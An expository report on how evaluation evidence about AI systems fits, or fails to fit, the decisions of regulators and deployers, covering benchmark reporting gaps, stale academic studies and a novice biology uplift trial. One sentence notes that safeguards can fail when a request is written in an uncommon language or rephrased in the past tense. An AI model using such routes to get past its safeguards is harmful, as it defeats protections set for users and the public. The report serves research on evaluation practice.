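# The mismatch between those who produce AI evaluation data and the regulators and deployers who use it

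## Who produces evaluation data, who uses it, and where the two fail to match

Evaluation data are the results of tests, trials or monitoring of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, along with a description of how the testers obtained them. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic AI tool needs such data, and so does the regulator that must decide whether the vendor may sell the tool. Neither usually produces its own. Most evidence about what AI systems can do and how safe they are comes from the companies that build them, academic groups and specialist testers. These producers test for their own reasons, such as improving a model or publishing a finding. Users must base decisions on this evidence, often without the means to repeat the tests.

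### The parties and the decisions they face

Developers build AI models and systems, and act as vendors when they sell a product. OpenAI tests its own models before release and reports the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safety measures. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models is an academic producer; its HELM project scores many language models on a common set of tests. METR, a non-profit, is a third-party evaluator, meaning it tests systems it neither builds nor deploys. Governments also produce evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and has published Inspect, a tool for building and running evaluations.

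The main users of evaluation data are regulators and deployers. One regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides which medical devices may go on sale. A deployer is any organisation that puts an AI system to use, such as a company, public agency or hospital. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of a US hospital with five AI tools. None of the tools met the expectations created by their accuracy scores, which were measured against experts' labels.

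Users face several different decisions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | What the evidence has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Regulator | Is the system acceptably safe for its stated use? |
| Restrict | Regulator or deployer | Which uses or users carry the risk, and would a limit remove it? |
| Buy | Deployer | Does it do this job, here, better than the alternative? |
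| Configure | Deployer | How do the settings change the errors? |
| Monitor | Both | Has performance moved since the last test? |
| Withdraw | Both | Is the harm now large enough to justify losing the service? |

Developers, regulators and the organisations that adopt AI systems all use the term "capability evaluation", which hides differences in what they want to learn. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, observes that developers and regulators test a system to learn whether it is safe to deploy, while the organisations adopting it want to know whether it can automate particular tasks.

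Responsibility is also unclear. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gave an early account of what each party needs in *User needs for AI assurance* (2021). The report describes developers who regard their product as a tool that the buyer must use correctly, and buyers who expect the developer to have made the tool work. Both may want a good outcome but prefer the other to be accountable for it.

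### Three failures that need no dishonesty

Users can have three problems with evaluation evidence. It may not fit the decision, because the test measures something other than what the user needs to know. It may be out of date, because the system or its use has changed since the test. Or the user may be unable to check it, because a party with a stake in the result holds the records. Bad faith makes all three problems worse, but the division of labour between producers and users is enough to cause them.

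Evaluation data fits its users poorly because a producer designs a test once, for a wide audience, while each user comes to it later with a particular decision to make in a particular setting. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in September 2024 and found that researchers could treat a higher score as progress in itself. People in product and policy work needed to know whether a model was good enough in absolute terms, which they could seldom tell from the scores. Missing context in published scores adds to the difficulty. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that the usual evaluations hide the operating conditions that determine whether a deployment succeeds. They propose that people who know a setting should first define, in observable terms, what matters there.

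Regulators widen the gap when they leave the design of tests to industry. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes testing a core activity but avoids prescribing how much testing is enough. The FDA's guidance on AI in regulatory decision-making ties the credibility of evidence to its context of use and sets no fixed performance thresholds. Regulators have good reason for this restraint, because a detailed test written into the rules would quickly become outdated, but it leaves producers to decide what the tests measure.

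Evaluation evidence goes out of date because AI systems keep changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Deployers change systems too. The report describes an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A deployer who adjusted a chatbot's tone in this way could not detect the added errors from either the old benchmark scores or new ones.

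Delay can also arise on the user's side. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluation programme delivered findings every two weeks for five months, during which the firm changed its production system three times. This suggests that the firm was limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, although a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

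### Information that stays with the developer

Bengio and colleagues discuss the difficulty of checking evidence as a problem of information asymmetries. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. They leave much of this undisclosed and treat some of it as proprietary, so outsiders often do not know it.

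Training data are the report's leading example. Companies have legitimate reasons to disclose little about them, including intellectual property, competition and model security. But withholding these details can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and it deprives auditors of information they need, because training data strongly shape a model's behaviour. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge.

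Cost is the other obstacle. Developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the trend holds, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Independent researchers therefore cannot rebuild a model to check a claim about it. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, so an outsider may be examining a weaker model than the company's best. Bengio and colleagues report some improvement. Researchers now have more capable open-weight models to study, and several jurisdictions have introduced transparency and incident-reporting rules, though too recently for anyone to know how useful they will be.

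Access to a model alone would not remove the asymmetry. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of imbalance between AI companies and those who request evidence from them, including the model itself, documentation of design decisions, computing power, and logs of how people use a system and how it behaves in practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company uses only in-house, so they do not know what to ask about.

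Slanted reports also harm honest developers, whose accurate reports look much like slanted ones from the outside, so a careful regulator has to discount both. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, compare AI capabilities to what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot directly assess. Buyers rely on test scores as a proxy, and regulators rely on public signals, incident reports and press coverage.

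### What one hundred clean trials can show

Sound data can fail to fit a decision. Suppose a producer runs 100 independent trials of a chatbot and observes no harmful output, but a deployer will put the chatbot in front of customers only if the rate of harmful output is below 1%. The producer's result doesn't establish that the rate is below that threshold.

If the true rate is *p*, one trial comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all 100 come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

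(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

Passing all 100 trials rules out a harmful-output rate above about 3%, at the 95% confidence level, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% would pass all 100 trials about 13% of the time. For a deployer with 10,000 conversations a month, a rate at the upper bound would mean almost 300 harmful outputs a month.

To support the claim that the rate is below 1%, the producer needs enough clean trials that a system at exactly 1% would be unlikely to pass them all:

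0.99^*n* < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That requires 299 trials with no harmful outputs, or 473 if one trial produces a harmful output. The producer made no mistake by stopping at 100 trials, which are plenty if it wanted to know whether a new version improves on an old one that failed 10 trials in 100.

The bound also depends on which prompts were tested. If the tester wrote ten prompts and ran each of them ten times, the result may carry little more information than ten trials, and ten clean trials exclude only rates above 26%. A larger sample also doesn't help if the prompts differ from what real users type. A thousand trials in English, for example, would miss failures in other languages. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards can fail when someone writes in a language uncommon in the training data or rephrases a harmful request in the past tense.

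Barnett and Thiergart (2024) generalise the point in *Declare and Justify*. A test for dangerous capabilities supports a claim of safety only if the testers considered every relevant threat, the test task is a good stand-in for the dangerous one, and the testers drew out the model's full ability. If a developer cannot justify such assumptions, they argue, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond the specific tests. They want regulators to require developers to publish and defend the assumptions, and to stop development if the defence is inadequate. Whether to stop development also depends on how one weighs the drawbacks of delay, so one can accept their reasoning about inference without accepting that last step.

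### Naming the decision before designing the test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to establish who will use the results, and for which decision, before designing an evaluation. Its running example is a decision-maker choosing whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, given the worry that it could enable software developers without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

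The testers first ask whether the decision will rest on their results alone, and whether experts will interpret those results or an automatic rule will turn them into a verdict. Gekker and colleagues assume that experts will analyse the results, and that the decision-maker cares only about the coming year and its own jurisdiction. These assumptions reduce the work, since a state without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario.

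The next step is to define the threat. In the example, the decision-maker is concerned with insiders, meaning developers who already work for the infrastructure's operator. These developers can program and know the target, so the testers can leave out general programming skill and outside reconnaissance. They concentrate on lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one machine to others on the same network and can still run malicious code. They then set a threshold, counting the system as dangerous if 10% of the time it can generate code that enables this movement and does damage, such as wiping a server. The testers can try the code against the security products that certified operators in that state use. Gekker and colleagues want agreement on the threshold during design, because a dispute after the results are in does far more harm.

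A ready-made test would have served this decision-maker badly. Several research groups have measured models' hacking ability with challenges from CSAW, a long-running security competition, but some of them test general computer science, such as searching a maze. The threshold also determines how much testing is enough. By the arithmetic above, ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 clean trials, while ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299.

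The advice comes from practitioners at Pattern Labs, which designs evaluations, and they leave testing it experimentally to future work. It is easiest to follow when there is one decision-maker. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, supplies evaluation data to thousands of deployers and several regulators, and cannot design a test around each of their decisions. Deployers and regulators therefore have to do some of the work of stating the question a test should answer.

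### When developers should produce the evidence

Users need not distrust all the evaluation data that developers produce. Developers have the fullest access to a model, including versions without safety training, which testers may need to see what it can do. They also employ much of the relevant expertise and are the first to learn what a new model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release, after their own testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. An outside evaluator who gained access only at release could not have informed that decision.

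*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends third-party assessment partly because even a fully transparent developer can disclose only what it has found out. But a third-party evaluator that depends on repeat business from the companies it assesses has a motive to please them.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, therefore let the answer vary with the test. They consider four arrangements: a government institute develops the test alone, it does so jointly with contractors, a funded third party does it, or the AI company does. Some of their criteria concern the risk:

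- how specialised the necessary expertise is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how well the producer's incentives align with preventing the harm

Others concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires
- what it costs to develop
- what technical skill it takes
- how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works

Thurnherr and colleagues would first ask who can develop a given test, and then which of those producers are suitable, based on their speed and independence. If a capable producer's interests differ from the public's, the next question is whether a public body would notice a defective test, and how soon.

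They apply the criteria to two examples. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep access to the model, so they assign it to government institutes. A study of whether a model helps novices with unclassified biological information needs subject expertise but little special access. They would fund several third parties to do this, and possibly also require companies to develop their own tests, provided that others can verify those tests.

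## Published test scores and the buyers and officials who read them

No matter who develops a test, most buyers and officials see the result as a number on a public page. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The number may appear in a developer's announcement, an academic paper or a leaderboard that ranks many models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 of these public results, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and checked what information accompanied the scores.

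### How the researchers built the audit

The team first worked out what a useful report should contain. They searched the literature, found 748 candidate papers and kept the 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from these papers. The team then turned the recommendations that can be checked in published documents into 28 fields, such as a benchmark's goals, its intended uses and its known limitations. The audit does not cover decisions that evaluators make before a test, such as whether to run a pilot.

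Software filled in most of the fields from two existing collections. Every Eval Ever, a community repository, holds scores from 30 organisations, with fields for the settings and the tester's relationship to the developer. Auto-BenchmarkCards holds benchmark descriptions that a language model drafts from the benchmarks' papers and online repositories. The software also had to match names, because one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

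Between February and April 2026, the team also interviewed people who produce or use evaluations. The paper gives the number of interviewees as ten in some places and twelve in others, but its appendix lists twelve.

### What the headline figures measure

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
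| Documentation fields filled for the median benchmark | 10.7% | 28 fields, across 635 benchmarks |
| Model-benchmark pairs with results from only one party | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs |
| Groups of scores in which organisations differ by more than 5% of the scale | 51.9% | 94 of 181 groups |
| Basic settings that developers filled in | 0.0% | 180 pairs that developers and third parties both reported |
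| Basic settings that third parties filled in | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |

The rerun figure is based on a lenient standard. For an ordinary benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues looked for two settings, the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the maximum output length. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, they also looked for the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Every agentic result lacked the plan and the limits. A result that meets the standard may still be impossible to repeat, because the audit does not check for the random seed or the hardware.

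The audit checks the collected record, so an empty field does not prove that the tester kept the setting secret. A temperature that a developer published in an appendix counts as missing if nobody copied it into the repository. This matters most for the comparison between developers and third parties, because some third-party results come from testing software that can log its own settings, while many developers' scores probably reach the repository as bare numbers from an announcement. The 180 pairs are also less than 0.4% of the pairs in the audit. Developers still left more of the fields empty than third parties did, but third parties left more than four-fifths of the same fields empty.

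The median documentation score of 10.7% reflects the coverage of one collection, Auto-BenchmarkCards, more than how well benchmark creators document their work. The score equals three fields out of 28, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a description in the collection, so the median benchmark is very likely one without a description. Among the benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 has results, the 64 with a description score 93% for completeness and the rest score 11%. Completeness also doesn't measure quality, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that developers could present a high completeness score as if it did.

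The 98.2% figure means that hardly anyone repeats anyone else's test. It is not the share of results that only a developer vouches for. Outsiders supplied 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5, and developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The agentic share matters because firms that want to automate work depend on that kind of test.

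Organisations often disagree when they repeat a test, but the 51.9% disagreement rate comes from a small, unrepresentative group. Testers choose what to repeat, and they tend to choose well-known models. The same paper reports disagreement in only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter, or about 65 of 900. This figure is lower probably because most of those pairs have no score on a shared metric and can't be compared. Neither figure gives an error rate for results that nobody has repeated.

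Some of the disagreement may not be real. The 5% threshold ignores chance, which matters on short tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. The audit's software also makes errors in matching benchmark names, and it identified only 77.4% correctly in a check of 200. Merging two different benchmarks creates false disagreement, and splitting one benchmark in two hides repeated tests. In the most striking disagreement, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

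The collection also over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and it covers only language models. It therefore provides little evidence about a small model working in Swahili and none about a diagnostic device. Within those limits, the finding about missing settings is the most useful for a buyer, because it describes what information a reader can find in the collected record.

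### One score on its way to a buyer

Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to check the arithmetic in its clients' invoices, and a vendor's page advertises that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The firm and page are invented, but Ghosh and colleagues trace the score to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The score is for MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, so it means three wrong answers.

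Three organisations have published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% on the site LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. The low score implies about 76 wrong answers out of 500, and the high one five or six. Chance cannot explain a gap of 14 percentage points on a test of this length, where the standard error is below two points. The testers may have used different settings, prompts or versions of the model, but a buyer cannot tell which of these differed, or which score is closer to what it would get in its own tests.

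| What the firm needs to know | What it is likely to find |
|---|---|
| The settings | Of the 213 public results for GPT-5, 202 lack the temperature or the output limit |
| The version | A product name, which can cover several dated versions, including some no longer on sale |
| Whether the test fits the task | Competition problems, and no invoices |
| What errors would cost | A share of correct answers, with nothing on how large or how noticeable the mistakes were |
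| Who ran the test | Usually a name, but seldom who paid the tester or on what terms |

Details such as the output limit matter because a model that reaches the limit before it states its answer gets the problem wrong. If the tester allowed long answers and the firm sets a short limit to save money, the firm may see errors that never appeared in the test.

ISED advises evaluators to disclose most of what is in this table. Its list covers the purpose of the test, the context of use, the method, the version and settings, the statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. A buyer could send that list to a vendor as a set of questions. ISED also accepts that evaluators should withhold some material, though the reasons for doing so don't apply to the temperature setting. Publishing a full set of test questions lets later models train on them, and publishing successful attacks on a model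 helps anyone who wants to misuse it.

ISED's list omits the cost of errors, which only the buyer can supply. If the tool saves the firm $2 per invoice and an undetected mistake costs $150, the firm breaks even at an error rate of 2/150, or about 1.3%. At 1.1%, the error rate implied by the higher MATH-500 score, it would gain 35 cents per invoice. At 15.3%, implied by the lower score, it would lose almost $21 per invoice. But both rates come from competition problems, so the firm would have to try the tool on its own invoices. By the arithmetic in the previous section, it would need 224 in a row without a mistake to be confident that the error rate is below break-even.

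Officials also have to judge whether test scores support claims about broad abilities. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. The paper applies these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly 65% of the time. In the researchers' judgement, which they describe as subjective, a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer would need more evidence to extend the claim to other sciences or to open-ended questions. Some developers have claimed that a high score demonstrates general reasoning, but the researchers find little support for this. An official who reads too much into a score might trust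 an unsafe system or restrict a safe one. Scores can also have legal consequences, because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act draws on benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk.

### What officials and technical staff asked for

Ghosh and colleagues class five of their twelve interviewees as policy people, though three of them also run or manage evaluations. All five wanted to know who had reported a score and wanted clear conclusions, because policy staff have little time to piece together technical details. Requests for fuller documentation also came mainly from the policy interviewees. Nearly all the technical interviewees and most of the policy ones asked whether someone else could rerun the test. People in both groups wanted to know whether they could compare scores from different sources.

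The researchers responded by building two views of the same record. The research view lists each missing setting and shows which settings differ when scores conflict. The summary view uses plain sentences, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. It also briefly explains what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. One policy interviewee praised the time this saves. That is weak evidence that the tool works, since the researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks and asked them about the researchers' own product. None of the twelve job descriptions mentions buying AI systems, so the interviews are better evidence about officials and testers than about deployers.

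In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts and concluded that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers tend to read them only at a high level because they lack time and technical background. This conclusion rests on two of the ten interviewees, a policy researcher and someone who works on delivering evaluations and developing standards, so it is an outside view of how policymakers read. Four interviewees said reports should set different priorities for different readers.

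Some of the experts also said that people judge evaluators informally by their reputation and past work. A newcomer cannot do that, and published reports offer little help. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and third parties, and scored how fully each one described its context, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. Reports averaged 1.25 for what they tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for the access and resources the testers had. They averaged 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which covers how the testers were chosen and who paid them. Only three reports gave any such information, and it mostly concerned people hired to provide a human score for comparison. No report stated when its findings would stop applying, for instance after the model was trained further.

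These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report could earn full marks for the item on outside review if it stated that it had received none and explained why. Rules gave evaluators little reason to disclose more. Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, eight called for information about the integrity of the process and two called for information about testers' access and resources.

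### Whom the tests serve

Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that these gaps arise because evaluations are designed mostly for model developers and product teams. Test methods come from model development, where researchers hold conditions constant to compare versions of a model. This removes the variety in how people phrase requests, work around poor answers or give up on a tool. A developer can treat that variety as noise, but for a deployer it may determine whether the tool is worth having. A manager wants to know whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, whether employees are losing skills, and whether liability is shifting to frontline workers.

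As a remedy, Schwartz and Waters propose the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), which would run large trials paid for by sponsors. Panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and report what they did, including when they ignored the system or went back to their old methods. Software would give the system the same tasks in scripted conversations. By comparing the two sets of results, a transport company, for example, could learn which steps in routing or notifying customers still need a dispatcher. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own forum and give no trial results. They rely on argument and other people's research, such as a workplace study in which generative AI made work more intense and fragmented instead of freeing up time.

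The audit of public scores supports part of their claim. All the benchmark records included a score, while few described intended uses or limitations. But the temperature and output limit settings are also missing, and engineers outside the developer need those at least as much as buyers do. Developers have their own logs and do not need the public record to improve a model. The published scores may therefore be more useful for comparison and publicity than for engineering.

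Developers' choices about what to measure complicate the claim further. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. They checked how well these covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 on a scale of detail from 0 to 3, against 2.64 for third-party evaluations. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers scored each developer's report on all seven topics but found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each topic, so almost all of it was bound to cover its topic in some depth.

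Developers gave the most attention to sensitive content, such as hate speech, and only 8% of their reports mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation. Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. These groups are small and contain different models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

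Ten interviews with people at organisations that develop models help to explain this pattern. One said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Several said that good methods do not yet exist for some topics, so not every gap is a choice. Sensitive content gets attention, according to one interviewee, because corporate customers worry about damage to their reputations and already include toxic output in their risk management. So developers do test for things that deployers care about, at least when the deployers are paying customers with a specific concern. FRAME's claim is too broad if it means that tests ignore deployers altogether. It fits better with concerns that customers have not yet asked developers to address, such as rework or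 lost skills.

Reuel also co-wrote the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, *Audit Cards* and the policy brief by Salaudeen and colleagues. The four works examine different material, but their agreement on the need for more disclosure carries less weight than agreement among four unconnected teams would.

Producers can reply to FRAME that one developer cannot design tests around thousands of deployers (see the previous section). Salaudeen and colleagues note that developers test abstract skills such as reasoning because they have no concrete use in view and assume that such skills will help with many tasks. Reuel and colleagues observe that the developer of a model often lacks the knowledge of setting needed to test a finished application built on it. Readers can also use general benchmarks to narrow twenty candidate models down to three with little effort or expense. Schwartz and Waters themselves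 describe capability benchmarks as "still necessary". FRAME's own trials would reduce the problem of fit but not eliminate it, because they use a panel working through a sample task rather than the deployer's staff doing their jobs.

This reply explains two of the gaps the accounting firm found, the fit of the test and the consequences of errors. It does not justify leaving out the settings, the version or the tester's interests. The tester already knows these, they are the same for every reader, and publishing them would take a few lines.

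The remaining evidence has to come from the deployer. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both record 94% accuracy. One introduced the model in a randomised order so it could compare results with and without it. It also logs each case in which a clinician overrules the model, and watches for changes in performance. The other let clinicians use the model whenever they found it helpful and kept only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can tell whether the model improved on its previous standard of care, although a vendor could truthfully advertise the same score to both.

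## Academic studies that test superseded models

Even a study that reports every setting can mislead a buyer or an official, because the model it tested may no longer be the one in use. Academic research is especially prone to this because developers release new models every few weeks or months, while a study has to go through design, testing, writing and peer review. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far the models tested in academic studies trail the best models available.

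### How the audit measured the gap

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, and reported a numerical result. A language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek sorted the papers and extracted the names of the tested models from titles and abstracts. It also read the full text of 4,766 papers, and two human coders checked a sample of its work.

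The audit rated models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. A paper's gap is the ECI score of the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their test, minus the score of the best model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers.

The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which the audit uses as a comparison. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals roughly ten months of progress. About 17% of papers had no gap because they tested the best model available at the time.

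The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. These figures imply that researchers moved to better models only about two-thirds as fast as developers improved them.

A second audit, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), examined 11,628 PubMed records and measured how long the newest model named in each study had been out when the study appeared. That interval grew from 1.33 quarters in 2023 to 6.08 in 2026, or from about four months to a year and a half. The two audits' results support each other, but the second is not a replication because its measure includes time spent in peer review, which the ECI gap leaves out.

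### Age, price and settings

Some papers lag because they test old models. According to the audit, the best model tested in 995 of the papers from 2025 and early 2026 was GPT-3.5 or earlier, but only 207 of them name such a model. Most of the others refer to "ChatGPT" without a version, which the audit counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from June 2023. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assigned the version by date, the median gap for the whole collection fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

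Other papers lag because the researchers chose a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the same developer sold a stronger one, such as GPT-4o. The audit found 4,014 papers for which a stronger model from the same family had come out within 90 days of the tested one. The median difference was 12.63 points, but this figure is not robust. It covers only papers for which a stronger model existed, so it could not have been zero. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart in the audit's data. Using OpenAI's release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, reduces the median to 8.54 points. On Artificial Analysis's index, the median difference is zero. The audit is therefore weak evidence of how much capability researchers give up by testing cheaper models.

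The ECI gap does not reflect the settings a study used, because Epoch AI takes each model's best score on a benchmark across different settings. A study that tests the strongest model with its reasoning mode off, so that the model answers without first working through the problem at length, therefore shows no gap. Papers often omit this setting. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether it was on. Public leaderboards also omit settings, as the previous section described.

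Abstracts make this harder to notice. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of them state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the share has risen over time. The estimate depends somewhat on judgement. It is 50.2% if only one human coder's labels are used as the standard, and 58.6% if only the other's are. A hospital manager who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may not learn that the researchers tested GPT-4o mini without reasoning or web search.

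### The missing test dates

Calculating the gap for the audit requires the date of each test, but only 18.4% of the full texts state one. The share is 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The calculated gap depends heavily on this assumption.

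| How the audit dates the tests | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication, unless stated | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, unless stated | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication, unless stated | 3.83 |
| Stated dates only (746 papers) | 3.52 |

Assuming an earlier test date shrinks the gap because the best model available then was weaker. For the 746 papers that state a test date, the median gap is about a third of the headline figure and close to the figure obtained by assuming a one-year delay between testing and publication. Researchers may typically test about a year before they publish, in which case the 180-day assumption makes their choice of model look worse than it was. But researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, and papers in medicine are more likely to state it, so the data do not show which explanation is right.

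The gap and its yearly growth stayed positive under every assumed delay and on two other capability scales. The claim that a typical study was a whole model generation behind when the researchers ran it is much less secure. But the delay before publication also matters to readers. If researchers test a current model and publish a year later, readers get evidence about a year-old model, even though the ECI gap on the test date was zero.

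### When an older study is still useful

Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any study with a newer model, so they do not know how many conclusions would change. They also found no significant difference in strength between the models used in papers with negative conclusions about AI and those used in papers with positive ones.

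Frontier models are the wrong comparison for many deployers. A school that pays for a small model to give feedback on essays learns more from a two-year-old study of that model than from a new study of one that costs twenty times as much. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to compare each tested model with the best one at an affordable price, defined as up to ten times the price of the cheapest basic model, but they lacked historical prices. That comparison would have been closer to a typical deployer's decision.

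How well a study holds up also depends on what it found. A 2024 study showing that a model could solve a problem is still good evidence that AI can solve it, because later models have generally been stronger. If the study showed that the model could not, it becomes weaker evidence about AI in general with each new release. Whether reliability will improve or decline is harder to predict, since further training can make a model worse, as it did in the experiment with warm-sounding chatbots described in the first section.

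The audit did not measure some other reasons researchers use older models. Access to the newest models costs money that a grant may not cover, and a careful design takes time. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested models a median of 4.6 quarters older than those in other studies, and that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer has since discontinued. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs. They attribute the trials' greater lag to the choice of model rather than the length of the research. But the length may also contribute, because researchers cannot know at the outset which families a developer will drop, and a slow trial gives the developer more time to drop one.

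### A trial of laboratory novices

Outdated evidence is a more serious problem when a regulator uses it to judge a danger. One fear is that AI could let more people make biological weapons by supplying skills that beginners lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question.

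In one randomized trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted a set of tasks that together served as a proxy for the skills needed to produce a virus. They were randomly assigned to use only the internet (76 people) or the internet and AI (77 people), and worked without human guidance for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

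This result leaves open whether AI made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

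The models also changed during the trial. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Participants could therefore use GPT-5 in at most 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 in at most five, so the result provides little evidence about either model. The developers' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off throughout.

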